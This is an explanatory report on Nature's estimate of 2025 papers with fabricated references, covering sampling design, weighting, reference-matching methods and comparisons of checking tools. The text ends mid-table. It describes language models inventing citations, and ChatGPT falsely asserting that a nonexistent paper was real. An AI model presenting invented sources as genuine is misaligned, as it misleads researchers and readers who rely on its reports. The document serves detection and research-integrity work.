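# How Nature sampled and checked 2025 papers for fabricated AI-generated references

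## What Nature reported and what a fabricated reference is

A scholarly paper ends with a list of references to the earlier works it relies on. A fabricated reference is an entry for a work that does not exist. Careless and dishonest authors produced some of these long before chatbots, but the number has climbed since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and researchers began to write with large language models, programs that generate text from patterns in a vast body of earlier text. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched for the works behind 111 million references in four large archives of papers. The share it could not trace held roughly steady until late 2022 and rose sharply in 2023.

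In April 2026, the news team of the journal Nature published an estimate of how many papers from 2025 contain references to works that seem not to exist. The team worked with Grounded AI, a British company that sells citation-checking software. They examined more than 4,000 publications from five large publishers and confirmed that 65 of them, about one in sixty, had at least one such reference. At that rate, more than 110,000 of the roughly seven million scholarly publications from 2025 would have one.

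This account of the analysis relies on reports by Grounded AI and outside writers, which vary in quality. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) and Badalova and Mayr's *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), a paper on detection software, both give the broad finding that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 may contain invalid references generated by AI. The precise counts come from *Tens of thousands of scientific papers now cite sources that don't exist*, an article in The Slop, a site that calls itself an AI newsroom. That is a weak source for such important figures, though they are consistent with one another and with the broad finding.

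### What a reference contains

A reference is a set of facts about one work. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) gives a typical example, for a 1973 paper by H. Small on co-citation. The reference lists the author, year, title, journal (*Journal of the American Society for Information Science*), volume and issue (24, number 4), pages (265 to 269) and DOI (10.1002/asi.4630240406).

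These facts overlap, which makes checking possible. A reader who doubts the Small reference can search for the title, or open volume 24, issue 4 of the journal and see what starts on page 265. If the work is real, both searches should lead to the same paper.

A third route is the digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent identifier that a publisher or repository assigns to a work and registers with a description of the work and its current web location. When someone enters a DOI in a resolver, the service looks up the registered location and redirects them to the right page, even if the journal has since changed owners or websites. Registration agencies such as Crossref also let software query the records in bulk.

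A working DOI proves only that some work carries that identifier. Nick Morley, a co-founder of Grounded AI, gives an example in a trade article on published errors (Morley, in *The fake citation landscape*). A reference to a 2020 paper on thyroid nodules in the journal *Cancer Cytopathology* has a DOI that resolves to a different article, and the cited paper does not appear to exist. Morley also found a real paper on tooth bleaching cited with an invalid DOI, which a typing mistake or a fault in the software that reads PDFs can cause.

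### Why a language model can write a reference to nothing

A language model without a search tool can't look up references. It produces them as it produces any other text, one fragment at a time, each likely given the ones before it. Reference lists suit this process because they follow a regular pattern of surname, initial, year, title, journal, volume and pages. The topic also makes some surnames, journals and title phrases likelier than others. The model can therefore make every part of a reference plausible, but nothing in the process ties the whole to a record of a real paper. Tay, who heads data services at the library of Singapore Management University, compares it to asking a person to cite papers from memory.

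How often models fabricate references depends heavily on the model and the request. Zhao and colleagues collected experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which researchers asked models for citations, and the share of hallucinated citations ranged from 19.9% to 91.4%. Those rates are weak evidence of how common fabricated references are in published papers, since an author may notice and delete them.

Many authors do not notice fabricated references, partly because the entries tend to be neatly formatted and on topic, with believable dates and the names of well-known researchers in the field. In papers from the preprint server arXiv, Zhao and colleagues found that authors named in hallucinated references were 22.2% less likely than usual to match any real publication profile, so many of the names were invented too. When a name did match a real person, that person had on average 68.8% more publications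 than authors named in comparable genuine references. According to The Slop, Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, learned from a Google Scholar alert that he had been cited for a paper he had never written, in a journal where he had never published.

Giving the model a search tool helps prevent fabricated references, but how much depends on the design. Academic search products such as Consensus and Undermind retrieve real records first, then use ordinary code to check that each citation matches one of them. Tay ran 100 references from those two products through a checking service and found no fabricated ones, only small errors in details such as the year. A general chatbot that searches the open web has less protection, because the web already contains fabricated references. In late 2025, Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find a paper that does not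 exist. It answered that the paper was real and pointed to another journal's page, which only cited the same nonexistent paper.

### Fabricated, hallucinated and corrupted references

Morley's trade article gives a clear example of a fabricated reference. A paper in a Springer journal cites "Momentum-space topology in materials" by T. Holder and others, in *Nature Communications*, volume 12, from 2021. A Tobias Holder has published in that journal on related subjects, and a specialist would probably not question the entry. But Morley could find no such paper in the journal, and a wider search for the title found nothing similar.

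A hallucinated reference is a fabricated reference that a language model produced. Calling a reference hallucinated is therefore a claim about its cause, which is seldom documented. One documented case involves Maxim Topaz, a Columbia University researcher who later led an audit of references in biomedical papers for *The Lancet*. In a Chinese-language interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Topaz recalled using an AI chat tool to polish a commentary for a journal. He checked the citations because he knew that such tools invent things. The journal's editor still queried one, and it turned out that the tool had added a reference to a work that did not exist.

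A corrupted reference, by contrast, points to a real work but gets some of its details wrong. One paper in a Sage journal cites a 2015 study by Kramer and Boelk of conflict among families enrolled in hospice. The reference lists a social work journal, but Morley notes that the study appeared in the *Journal of Pain and Symptom Management*. A reader could still find it quickly by searching for the title.

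Language models can invent a publication or distort the details of a real one, as *CiteCheck* (2026), a paper on detection software, observes. People make both kinds of error too. Tay traced a nonexistent paper that had 43 citations on Google Scholar and found that some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before chatbots were in common use. This evidence is only suggestive, because the citing papers were of poor quality and their dates may be wrong. Still, people can create a reference to a nonexistent paper by copying someone else's typing error or confusing two similar papers. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, also allow for deliberate misconduct and for paper mills, which are businesses that sell ready-made manuscripts. A fabricated reference in a 2025 paper is therefore good reason to suspect a chatbot, but it does not prove that the author used one.

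Distinguishing fabricated references from corrupted ones matters even more when counting them, because corrupted references are so common. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* quotes the *Lancet* team's remark that about one in four references in medical journal articles contains an error. At that rate, almost any paper with thirty references would have several. A study that counted every wrong page number would flag nearly every paper and couldn't show how many contain references fabricated by AI.

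Most researchers judge whether a reference is fabricated by its title. Topaz and colleagues call a reference fabricated if its claimed title matches no existing publication, and Zhao and colleagues also look for nonexistent titles. *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (Veerbeek, 2026) describes a stricter test, which a Dutch team applied to papers by researchers at Dutch universities. A reference counted only if the title was untraceable and the journal, volume and page numbers also failed to lead to the work. The second condition excluded references in which only the title was wrong. When the team wrote to several of the researchers involved, the explanation was often a technical fault, such as an error in their bibliography software.

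It is less clear where Nature and Grounded AI drew the line. The Slop reports 65 papers with at least one "invalid" reference, which could cover either kind of error. *Large scale hallucinated citation problem in published literature* (Morley, 2026), a short post announcing the work, refers to "fake/frankenstein citations". "Frankenstein" is Grounded AI's name for references stitched together from pieces of genuine ones. Such a reference still leads to a real paper if its title is real and its authors are wrong, but not if its title is spliced from two others. The team must have used something close to the narrow meaning, since a count of all errors would have been far higher than one paper in sixty. It is not established whether some of the 65 papers were counted only because of badly corrupted references.

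### The analysis in outline

The work ran from a few thousand papers to a figure for a whole year in five steps.

1. The team drew its papers: more than 4,000 publications from 2025, from Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley.
2. It matched the references, which means searching bibliographic databases for the record that each one describes. References without a good match are flagged, that is, marked by software as suspicious before any person has looked at them.
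3. It judged the likely cause of the errors. For comparison, Morley writes, the company analysed 20,000 papers generated with ChatGPT, to learn which citation errors are characteristic of AI, and used the result to classify the errors in the published papers.
4. People checked the suspicious papers by hand, and 65 remained as confirmed.
5. The team extrapolated, applying the share of affected papers in the sample to the year's total output.

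The fourth step, the manual check, matters a great deal because software wrongly flags many sound references. Badalova and Mayr tested five freely available checking tools, none of them Grounded AI's, on 104 references, of which 71 were sound. The tools wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the sound ones. After a much longer screening process, the Dutch team examined the remaining references by hand and found that fewer than one in ten were fabricated. The rest were mostly works that databases cover badly, such as publications from before the internet, translated titles and book chapters behind paywalls. Veerbeek says that this manual check closely resembles the one Nature described, so the Dutch account is a useful guide to what the step involves, though not a record of what Nature's team did.

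But hand-checking can only remove false alarms. If the software wrongly accepts a fabricated reference in the second step, nobody checks it by hand, and the paper counts as clean in the final estimate.

### The interests of the parties

Grounded AI, which helped to measure the problem of fabricated references, sells a product called Veracity that checks whether the works in a reference list exist, whether their details are right and whether they are relevant. Northern Data's *Meet the startups* lists Joseph Shockman as chief executive and Morley and Konrad Rzezniczak as co-founders, and says the company set out to check the facts in AI output, starting with science and law. KnowledgeSpeak's *Beilstein partners with GroundedAI to strengthen citation verification* reports that eleven academic publishers and software vendors were using Veracity. It does not name them, so it is unclear whether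 any of the five publishers in the sample was a customer.

The company was also marketing Veracity heavily at the time. In March 2026, a few weeks before the Nature article, SciFlow (2026), a writing platform for academics, announced that it would build Veracity into its software. In a similar announcement with eWorkflow, which makes journal submission software, Shockman said that every submission platform "needs a robust citation verification system". A high estimate of fabricated references supports that pitch, and in a post, Morley put the number of affected papers in the hundreds of thousands, above the figure that others attribute to Nature.

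Springer Nature, which publishes Nature, is one of the five publishers whose papers the team sampled. It has a commercial interest in the team finding fewer papers with fabricated references, since each paper confirmed to contain them embarrasses its publisher. Springer Nature has already had several such cases. In March 2026, Retraction Watch covered one of them, an article on bowel surgery in which a librarian had found that 12 of the 14 references did not exist.

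These interests matter more for some parts of the result than for others. A publisher can check in a few minutes whether a reference leads to a real work, and spokespeople for all five publishers said they would investigate the flagged papers. If the company had inflated the list of 65, it would have taken a considerable risk with the firms it hopes to sell to. Outsiders would find it much harder to check the choices of which papers to sample and how far to extrapolate the result.

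## Drawing the sample of papers

Outside accounts say little about how the team chose its roughly 4,000 papers. Morley's post calls the five publishers the "top 5 publishers". Neither The Slop nor DevelopmentCorporate's *AI Hallucinated Citations Are a 110,000-Publication Problem* (2026), a blog post for software investors, describes the selection. It is unclear which list of publications the team started from, whether it picked from that list at random, how many papers it took from each publisher, or how the sample was divided among fields and document types.

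These gaps matter because the team used its sample to estimate a share for the whole year's literature. Researchers draw a sample from a list called the sampling frame. A random sample gives direct evidence, within the limits of chance, only about the papers on that list.

The *Lancet* audit has a clearly stated sampling frame. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), Topaz's team scanned papers published between January 1, 2023 and February 18, 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers run by the US National Library of Medicine. Topaz gave 林 the exact number of papers, 2,471,758. This frame excludes economics papers and medical papers behind a paywall. For the Nature sample, readers know the year and the publishers, but not which of the publishers' papers could have been selected.

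### How to draw papers from a database

Anyone can draw a sample like this from a free database. Crossref holds the records that publishers submit when they register DOIs, and OpenAlex, an open catalogue of several hundred million scholarly works, combines those records with others. It isn't known whether Nature's team used either database, but the databases' documentation shows which decisions are involved in drawing such a sample.

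To sample papers from Crossref, a researcher first filters the database. Crossref's *REST API filters* lists the available filters, including the organisation that owns the record, the type of document and a range of publication dates. The researcher then adds an instruction, described in Crossref's *Tips and tricks*, that returns a random selection of records. Chamberlain's *cr_r*, the manual page for a program that queries Crossref, gives a maximum of 100 random records per request. Sampling 800 papers from one publisher would therefore require at least eight requests, and the researcher would have to remove any duplicates.

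OpenAlex allows larger draws, of up to 10,000 works, according to its *Sample entity lists*. The researcher can supply a "seed", a number that makes the database return the same random papers in the same order each time. With the seed and the search conditions, an outsider could repeat the draw, at least until the database changed. A published list of the DOIs would be better still. OpenAlex also warns, in its *API Guide for LLMs*, against sampling by opening search results at random page numbers. Because results are ordered, papers on the same page tend to have something in common, so a few pages do not make a random sample.

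A large publisher owns many imprints, and a search under its main name can miss them. OpenAlex records each imprint's parent companies, so one search can find the whole group.

The year is also ambiguous. Crossref keeps separate dates for acceptance, online publication and print publication, while OpenAlex usually takes the earliest electronic date, according to OpenAlex's *Attributes*. An article that went online in December 2024 and was printed in March 2025 could therefore count as a paper from either year. The choice of date matters because the problem was growing quickly. In the *Lancet* audit, CIDRAP reports, one paper in 458 had a fabricated reference in 2025, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. A sample weighted towards the last months of 2025 would probably give a higher figure than one spread evenly over the year.

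The type of document also affects the result. Topaz told 林 that review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other papers. Topaz attributes this to reviews having longer reference lists and to researchers often using AI to summarise a large literature. If reviews made up a tenth of the literature but half of a sample, Topaz's rates would give 11.2 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the literature and 13.7 in the sample, an overestimate of about a fifth.

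Short items such as editorials, by contrast, lower the share of publications with a false reference, since a piece with three references has few chances to contain a false one. Filters do not remove them all, because OpenAlex's rules for assigning types miss letters and editorials that publishers registered as ordinary journal articles under titles that give no clue. The safest course is to count the same kinds of document in the sample and in the total to which the result is applied. It is not established which kinds are in the team's 4,000 publications or in the seven million.

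A researcher might also save work by choosing some journals at random and taking many papers from each. This method, called cluster sampling, is less precise than drawing the same number of papers individually, because papers in one journal go through the same editors and sometimes come from the same source. Topaz told 林 about a journal that published 11 papers in a single year, with the same two authors' names recurring. Together those papers contained 15 fabricated references, on several unrelated subjects. A sample of whole journals would include all 11 papers or none. If the sample had a few dozen journals, including one like this could noticeably change the estimate.

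### Missing reference lists and closed papers

The team needed a paper's reference list to check it, but the databases often lack one. Crossref's *References* explains that depositing references with Crossref is optional. In a blog post, Crossref (2026) reported that close to half of all its records have no reference information or too little to link them to the works they cite. That figure covers every kind of record from every year, so it probably understates how complete the 2025 articles of five large publishers are. Readers can check a publisher's coverage because each of Crossref's 23,000 members has a public dashboard showing it, according to Crossref's *New tool to report on completeness of open research information globally*.

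The gaps are worse among small journals. In *Metadata coverage and completeness of OJS journals in Crossref*, Kramer and Neylon (2025) examined journals that use Open Journal Systems, free publishing software popular with universities and scholarly societies, and found that only a minority deposited references with Crossref. Sampling only from Crossref papers with reference lists therefore excludes most of these journals.

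OpenAlex has its own reference lists, but they are useless for finding fabricated references. OpenAlex's *Citations* explains that the database tries to match each reference in a paper to a work it already holds, and drops the reference if it finds no match. A fabricated reference has no real work to match, so it normally won't appear in the list. If a paper cites 28 real works and two invented ones, OpenAlex may list only the 28 real ones. A reference missing from OpenAlex's list is not necessarily fabricated, because OpenAlex also drops references to real works that it does not hold or fails to match.

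The alternative is to take the references from the paper itself. This avoids missing deposits but requires access to the full text, and the five publishers keep many of their articles behind paywalls. OpenAlex offers PDFs of more than 60 million works, a small part of its catalogue. Some publishers provide Crossref with links to full texts for text mining, but a link does not guarantee free access. If the team kept only papers it could read without a subscription, its result applies only to open-access papers from the five publishers, which may differ from the publishers' other papers in field, authorship and journal.

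A narrower sampling frame doesn't bias the estimate if the missing papers are affected at the same rate as the others. But suppose a researcher can read 80% of a publisher's papers, and 1.5% of those are affected, compared with 3% of the unreadable ones. The true share is 1.8%, but the estimate from the sample will be about 1.5%. Sampling ten times as many readable papers would make that estimate more precise, but it would still be too low.

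### How many papers to take from each publisher

Suppose publisher A issues 900,000 papers a year, of which 1% are affected, and publisher B issues 100,000, of which 4% are affected. Together, 13,000 of their million papers are affected (9,000 from A and 4,000 from B), so the true share is 1.3%. A researcher who doesn't know this and draws 2,000 papers from each publisher would, on average, find the following.

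| Publisher | Papers issued | Papers sampled | Affected papers in sample | Papers that each sampled paper represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 450 |
| B | 100,000 | 2,000 | 80 | 50 |

The sample has 100 affected papers in 4,000, or 2.5%, nearly twice the true share. Even with perfect reference checks, this estimate would be too high, because B supplies half of the sample but only a tenth of the literature.

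The remedy is to weight each publisher's result by its share of the output:

Overall share = (A's share of output × A's rate) + (B's share of output × B's rate) = 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 4% = 1.3%

The last column of the table gives the same answer another way. Each paper sampled from A represents 450 papers, and each one from B represents 50. The 20 affected papers from A therefore represent 9,000 papers and the 80 from B represent 4,000, which add up to the correct total of 13,000. With more publishers, the sum has one term for each.

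Stratified sampling divides a population into groups, called strata, and samples each one separately. A researcher can avoid the need for weights by sampling each group in proportion to its size. Taking 3,600 papers from A and 400 from B would give about 36 and 16 affected papers, or 52 in 4,000, which is again 1.3%. A random draw from a combined list of both publishers' papers would produce close to the same split. Equal samples suit a study that compares publishers, because 2,000 papers give a much more precise estimate for B than 400 do, as long as the researcher applies the weights before giving an overall figure.

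Nature's team may not have needed weights. The reported total appears to be the sample's rate, 1.6%, multiplied by the year's output. That would be fine if each publisher's share of the sample matched its share of the five publishers' output. If the team took about 800 papers from each publisher, the error could be substantial. In a hypothetical case, four of the publishers have 10 of the 65 affected papers each and the fifth has 25. The weighted rate would then be 1.3% if the fifth publisher issued 5% of the group's papers, and 2.0% if it issued 40%. A breakdown of the 65 papers by publisher, with the size of each publisher's sample, would let anyone do the real calculation.

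### The choice of five large publishers

Restricting the study to five publishers was practical because each publishes papers in many fields and has staff who can answer questions about a suspicious article. Readers also recognize their names, and an affected paper from Elsevier or Wiley shows that the problem has reached well-known journals with established editorial procedures, which a sample full of obscure journals could not show.

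But these are only five of the more than 10,000 publishers that OpenAlex's *Key concepts* counts. The sample left out large specialist publishers such as IEEE, in engineering, and IOP Publishing, in physics, as well as Frontiers, a major open-access publisher. It also left out most university presses, the small journals that Kramer and Neylon studied, and the many computer science conferences that publish their papers elsewhere. The estimate of 110,000 papers applies the rate found at the five publishers to all of these.

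Both The Slop and DevelopmentCorporate argue that this makes the estimate too low, because large publishers have more money for checking manuscripts and so smaller ones must let more fabricated references through. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that the large publishers were spending that money on reference checks in 2025. DevelopmentCorporate's own account gives some reason to doubt this. It reports that two publishers outside the five have screening tools. IOP Publishing screens all submissions with Grounded AI's Veracity, and Frontiers has built its own tool, which finds possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts. Several major publishers told Nature that they were still exploring such screening. These reports don't show who was checking references when the 2025 papers were reviewed.

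Other differences between publishers could matter more than their budgets. Paper mills have good reason to target journals whose names will help a customer's career, and large publishers own many of those. Among small journals, one that accepts almost anything for a fee may receive far more manuscripts written with AI than a history journal does.

Other available figures do not show whether the 1.6% rate holds beyond the five publishers. The Slop cites an analysis of nearly 18,000 papers at three computer science conferences, in which 2.6% of the 2025 papers had at least one potentially hallucinated citation. DevelopmentCorporate mentions estimates of 2% to 6% for four other conferences, but these include references that the researchers could not verify or whose wording had changed. For NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, Fortune (2026) quotes the organisers' response to a finding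 by GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, that about 1.1% of papers had incorrect references. The *Lancet* audit, which was not limited to the five publishers, found a much lower rate of about 0.2% in 2025, but it covered biomedicine and used a different method. Some of these rates are above 1.6% and others below, and none comes from a sample of the publishers that Nature's team left out.

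The size of the error depends on how much of the literature comes from the five publishers and how common affected papers are elsewhere. If the five publish half of it, the true share is 2.3% if 3% of the other half is affected, and about 1.1% if only 0.5% is. A second sample, drawn from other publishers, could narrow this range. In 1,000 papers, it would contain about 16 affected ones at the rate found in the five publishers and 30 at a rate of 3%. Many small journals do not deposit their reference lists, so the researchers would have to read many of the lists from the papers themselves, but many of those journals are free to read.

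### What 4,000 papers can resolve

If the draw was random, a sample of 4,000 papers is large enough to show that affected papers are neither very rare nor very common at the five publishers. With 65 cases, chance alone could move the overall rate by roughly a quarter in either direction. The sample is much less useful for comparing publishers.

Suppose the team took 800 papers from each of the five publishers, and all five had the same underlying rate of 1.6%. Each publisher would then have about 13 affected papers on average. A count of rare events typically varies by about its own square root, which here is between three and four, and differences of twice that size are not unusual. One publisher could easily have 8 affected papers and another 18 by chance alone, so a ranking based on these counts would be mostly noise.

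Real differences would also be easy to miss. If 1% of one publisher's papers were affected and 2% of another's, samples of 800 from each would show a statistically significant difference, at the usual 5% level, less than half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the team would need about 2,300 papers from each publisher, or 11,500 from all five.

Dividing the sample by field leaves even fewer papers in each group. OpenAlex sorts research into four broad domains, such as the physical sciences, and then into 26 fields, such as computer science. An even split among the four domains would give each 1,000 papers and about 16 affected ones, enough to reveal a very large difference. An even split among the 26 fields would give each about 154 papers and two or three affected ones. Even if every field had the same rate, about two of them would have no affected papers in the sample. In practice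 the split would be uneven. Medicine might have enough papers for a rough estimate while philosophy had only a handful, so a field with no cases in this sample could still have a serious problem.

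## Checking each reference against real records

Software had to compare the references in the sampled papers with records of real works. Grounded AI presumably used its own product, Veracity, for this. Almost all public information about Veracity comes from press releases and Morley's writing.

The KnowledgeSpeak release says that Veracity reports mismatched details, references that lead nowhere, irrelevant citations and possible problems with self-citation. The SciFlow release adds retracted papers, sources that an editor would struggle to verify, and citations that may not support the sentences they are attached to. An announcement carried by ALPSP (2025), a publishers' association, says that eWorkflow would use Veracity to check every manuscript submitted through its system.

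Morley's trade article gives the best hint of the method. He recommends checking a suspicious journal reference both by its title and in the cited issue. Veracity automatically found all the article's examples, which include real papers cited with the wrong authors or journal, so the tool evidently compares more than titles.

Grounded AI has not published which databases Veracity searches, how closely two titles must agree, or how often it flags genuine references or passes false ones. None of the 2026 comparisons of checking tools discussed below includes Veracity. It is also unclear whether the team took its references from PDFs or from publishers' structured files. The choice can greatly affect the number of errors. But other groups have described their methods in detail, and any tool of this kind has to do much the same work.

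### How matching works

The software first extracts the reference list. This is easy when the file labels each reference, as publishers' XML files and LaTeX typesetting source files usually do. A PDF mainly records where each character sits on the page, so the software has to work out where the list starts and where each entry ends, and rejoin entries split across columns or pages.

It then splits each entry into fields such as authors, title, journal and year. *CiteCheck* applies fixed rules for common citation styles and uses a language model only when the rules fail to find the main fields. In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) measured how accurately their own checking tool, CiteTracer, performs this step. With rules alone, it extracted author lists correctly 85.6% of the time, which rose to 98.2% when a language model reread the text. Also giving the model an image of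 the entry raised the figure for titles from 96.5% to 98.5%, so about one title in 67 was still wrong before the search began.

Once the software has the fields, it looks for candidates, which are real records that the reference might describe. It sends the title to a database, which returns the closest matches. CiteCheck can start with arXiv if the reference seems to come from there. It then searches Crossref, Semantic Scholar (an academic search engine) and OpenAlex in turn, and searches the web if none of them has a good match. CiteTracer starts with a stored copy of records, which is faster, and adds each reference it verifies so that it doesn't have to search for the same work again.

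Next, the software scores each candidate for similarity and accepts the best one if its score passes a threshold. If no candidate is acceptable, the software runs a wider search and flags the reference if it still has no match.

A candidate with the right title may still differ from the reference in other fields, so CiteCheck has a language model rate their agreement from 0 to 10. A score below 1.25 means the reference is fabricated, 7.25 or more means it is correct, and anything between means it is corrupted. These cut-offs performed best when the developers tried every pair of values, in steps of 0.25, on 190 references whose status they knew. On 792 other references, the cut-offs gave the right label 88.9% of the time. The tool identified fabricated references very reliably, and most of its mistakes were confusing correct references with corrupted ones. The developers had used a language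 model to make the false references from a collection of physics papers, so false references in actual papers may be harder to classify.

### A worked example

One of Morley's examples shows how a similarity score behaves. A 2025 paper in a Taylor & Francis journal cites "Functional human beige adipocytes from induced pluripotent stem cells", a study of fat cells. The reference lists the authors as Gofflot, Chartoire, Vasseur and others, and the source as *Diabetes*, volume 66, 2017.

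CiteCheck compares titles by their Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. It first puts both titles in lower case and removes the punctuation. The score is then:

Similarity = (1 − number of edits ÷ length of the longer title) × 100

The real title has 69 characters, counting spaces. The cited title is identical, so it needs no edits and scores 100. The other rows of this table are hypothetical variations.

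| Title as the software reads it | Edits | Longer title | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the real title | 0 | 69 | 100 |
| "Brown" in place of "beige" | 4 | 69 | 94.2 |
| The journal name "Diabetes" run on to the end of the title | 9 | 78 | 88.5 |
| All spaces lost in reading the PDF | 8 | 69 | 88.4 |

Suppose the title with "brown" is fabricated. With a threshold of 90, the software would accept it and flag two garbled references to a real paper. With a threshold of 85, it would accept all three, and with a threshold of 95, it would flag all three. No threshold sorts them correctly, because the fabricated title is closer to the real title than the garbled ones are.

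Ordinary citing habits can lower a title's match score more than a bad PDF can. The *Lancet* audit's full title is "Fabricated citations: an audit across 2.5 million biomedical papers". If a citation omits the subtitle, the remaining 20 characters score only 31 when compared with the full title's 65 characters. A good tool needs to compare titles both with and without their subtitles.

The reference in the first row gets a perfect score despite a serious error in its author list. It credits Gofflot, Chartoire and Vasseur, real researchers who published together in the journal *Cell* in 2007, but Anne-Claire Guénantin, Nolwenn Briand, Émilie Capel and others wrote the *Diabetes* paper. A tool that matches only titles would pass this reference, while one that also compared surnames would find none of the three names in the real author list.

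### A published example with 111 million references

Zhao and colleagues have described their matching in more detail than Nature's team has. They searched for titles in several passes, each designed to correct for a reason the previous pass had failed to match genuine references.

| Pass | References still unmatched | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Title search in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex | 4.9% | 5.4 million |
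| Removal of non-academic sources | 2.33% | 2.6 million |
| New search with corrected titles | 1.54% | 1.7 million |

The team first searched for the references in an index on its own computers that combined records from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of them. The researchers inspected many of the failures by hand and found that they occurred mainly because the source was not an academic work or the software had extracted the title badly.

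Scholarly databases hold few news articles or web pages, so failing to find one there is weak evidence that it was fabricated. The analysis therefore used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to exclude unmatched entries that were unlikely to be academic references. This removed more than half of the unmatched entries. Because the model would also exclude an invented news article, the results cover only fabricated academic works.

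The team then re-extracted the titles of the remaining references more carefully and repeated the search, which found about a third of them. Together, the two passes cleared more than two-thirds of the initial failures.

Finally, the team searched Google Scholar, which covers many works that the other databases lack. They accepted a reference if the search returned a clearly matching record, or if there was consistent evidence that several papers had cited a work with the same title. The second rule allows for real works that exist only on paper or on an obscure website, but it also accepts a fabricated reference that several authors have copied. The nonexistent paper with 43 citations that Tay traced would probably have passed. Zhao and colleagues found that untraceable works that already appear in Google Scholar as references in other papers have increased steeply since 2024.

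Many of the remaining references were still genuine. In three of the four archives, the researchers estimated that less than 0.4% of references were hallucinated, even in August 2025. To account for the genuine ones, they treated the share of unmatched references from before chatbots as the normal level of error and counted only the excess. This method can estimate a total, but it cannot show which references are fabricated. Nature's team studied a single year and wanted to identify individual papers, so it had to judge each case separately.

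### Why genuine references fail to match

Errors in extracting text from PDFs can look like fabricated references. An audit of survey papers about AI reported that 17.0% of their references were "phantom" citations that could not be resolved. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a new version of the audit, withdrew that figure. The software had joined identifiers to the text that followed them, lost the spaces in titles and treated fragments of tables as references.

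Li and colleagues measured the effect by giving Hallucinator, a free checking tool, genuine references in two forms. It wrongly flagged 31 of 1,023 (3%) from clean, labelled data and 99 of 579 (17%) from PDFs. The PDFs contained 1,015 genuine references, so the tool gave no verdict on more than 400 of them.

Gaps in the databases cause false alarms even when extraction is perfect. In *HALLMARK*, a large test of checking tools, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) note that Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv each cover only part of the literature, so any one of them often lacks a real paper. The risk of a false alarm is greatest when software treats one failed search as proof that a reference is fake. When the researchers gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 a lookup tool, its false-alarm rate rose from about 13% to 43%, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing.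 They recommend flagging a reference only if all the sources lack it or a record contradicts it, and having a person decide the rest.

Papers published in 2025 cite many works from 2024 and 2025, which are especially hard to check. Databases take time to add new papers, and a language model without a search tool has no information about papers published after its training data ends. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5.1, used without a search tool, wrongly flagged 41% of genuine references from 2021 to 2023 and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025.

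A title search can also miss a real work cited under a translated title. For example, a paper in English may give the title of a German article in English, while the database holds only the original. The two titles share few words, so their similarity score is low. Morley warns readers to be careful with translations and hard-to-obtain journals before concluding that a paper does not exist.

In parts of physics and mathematics, references may give only the authors' names, journal, volume and page, so there is no title to search for. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method has limited coverage of fields where this is common. A checker can still look up the page in the journal, but that requires a different search and a database with complete page numbers.

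A reference may also give an author's name as "Kate" where the database has "Katherine", or spell a Chinese or Russian name differently. Li and colleagues put such cases in a separate category between real and hallucinated, together with blog posts, code repositories and forum threads. A tool can then flag an uncertain reference for a person to check without labelling it as hallucinated.

### How false references get through

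Matching titles alone can miss fabricated references that pair a real title with the wrong authors. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, describes a reference that gives the real title of a paper at SIGCSE, the field's main conference, and the correct year. But all four authors are wrong, and no paper in that year's proceedings starts on the page given. The audit counted the reference as hallucinated, but it would have passed a check that searched only for the title, because the paper exists.

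Comparing authors catches many more fabrications. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a tool that flagged 94 of 100 hallucinated citations already confirmed in papers from the NeurIPS conference. Most had plausible titles but authors who matched no real paper. Each of the six it missed happened to resemble a single real paper in both title and authors. The test contained no genuine references, so it could not measure how often the tool wrongly flags them.

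Kim and colleagues found that author lists swapped between papers and titles changed by a word or two were the hardest errors to detect for almost every language model they tested. A model can often detect a nonexistent conference, but it needs the exact record to detect these errors.

A tool that flags a corrupted reference is correct under a broad definition of a fabricated reference but raises a false alarm under a narrow one. When Kim and colleagues scored the tools again under a narrower definition, a different tool came first. An error rate for Veracity would therefore mean little unless Grounded AI also explained which errors it had counted.

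Errors in extracting references from a PDF can hide false references as well as create them. If the software misses an entry, it never searches for that work. In Li and colleagues' test, Hallucinator returned a result for only 800 of the 1,132 references in the PDFs that contained a deliberate error.

It is hard to measure how many fabricated references a tool misses in real papers because they are so rare. If a researcher checked 1,000 randomly selected references that the tool had accepted and found no fabrications, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean nearly 500 undetected fabrications in a sample of 160,000 references. Adding known fabrications to the reference lists is a much more efficient test. If a researcher added 100 and the tool flagged 90, it would be missing roughly a tenth of fabrications of that kind.

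### How checking tools performed in 2026

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, tested six general-purpose language models, the commercial checker GPTZero and their own system, also called CiteAudit, on references from real manuscripts. They had checked the references against authoritative records and labelled 2,889 as genuine and 467 as fake, counting references to real works with significant errors as fake. The table leaves out three openly available models, from the Mixtral, Llama and Qwen families, the best of which caught about half of the fakes.

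| Tool | Genuine references rejected | Fake references caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1,379 (48%) | 366 (78%) |
| GPTZero | 1,358 (47%) | 338 (72%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 756 (26%) | 349 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 412 (14%) | 351 (75%) |
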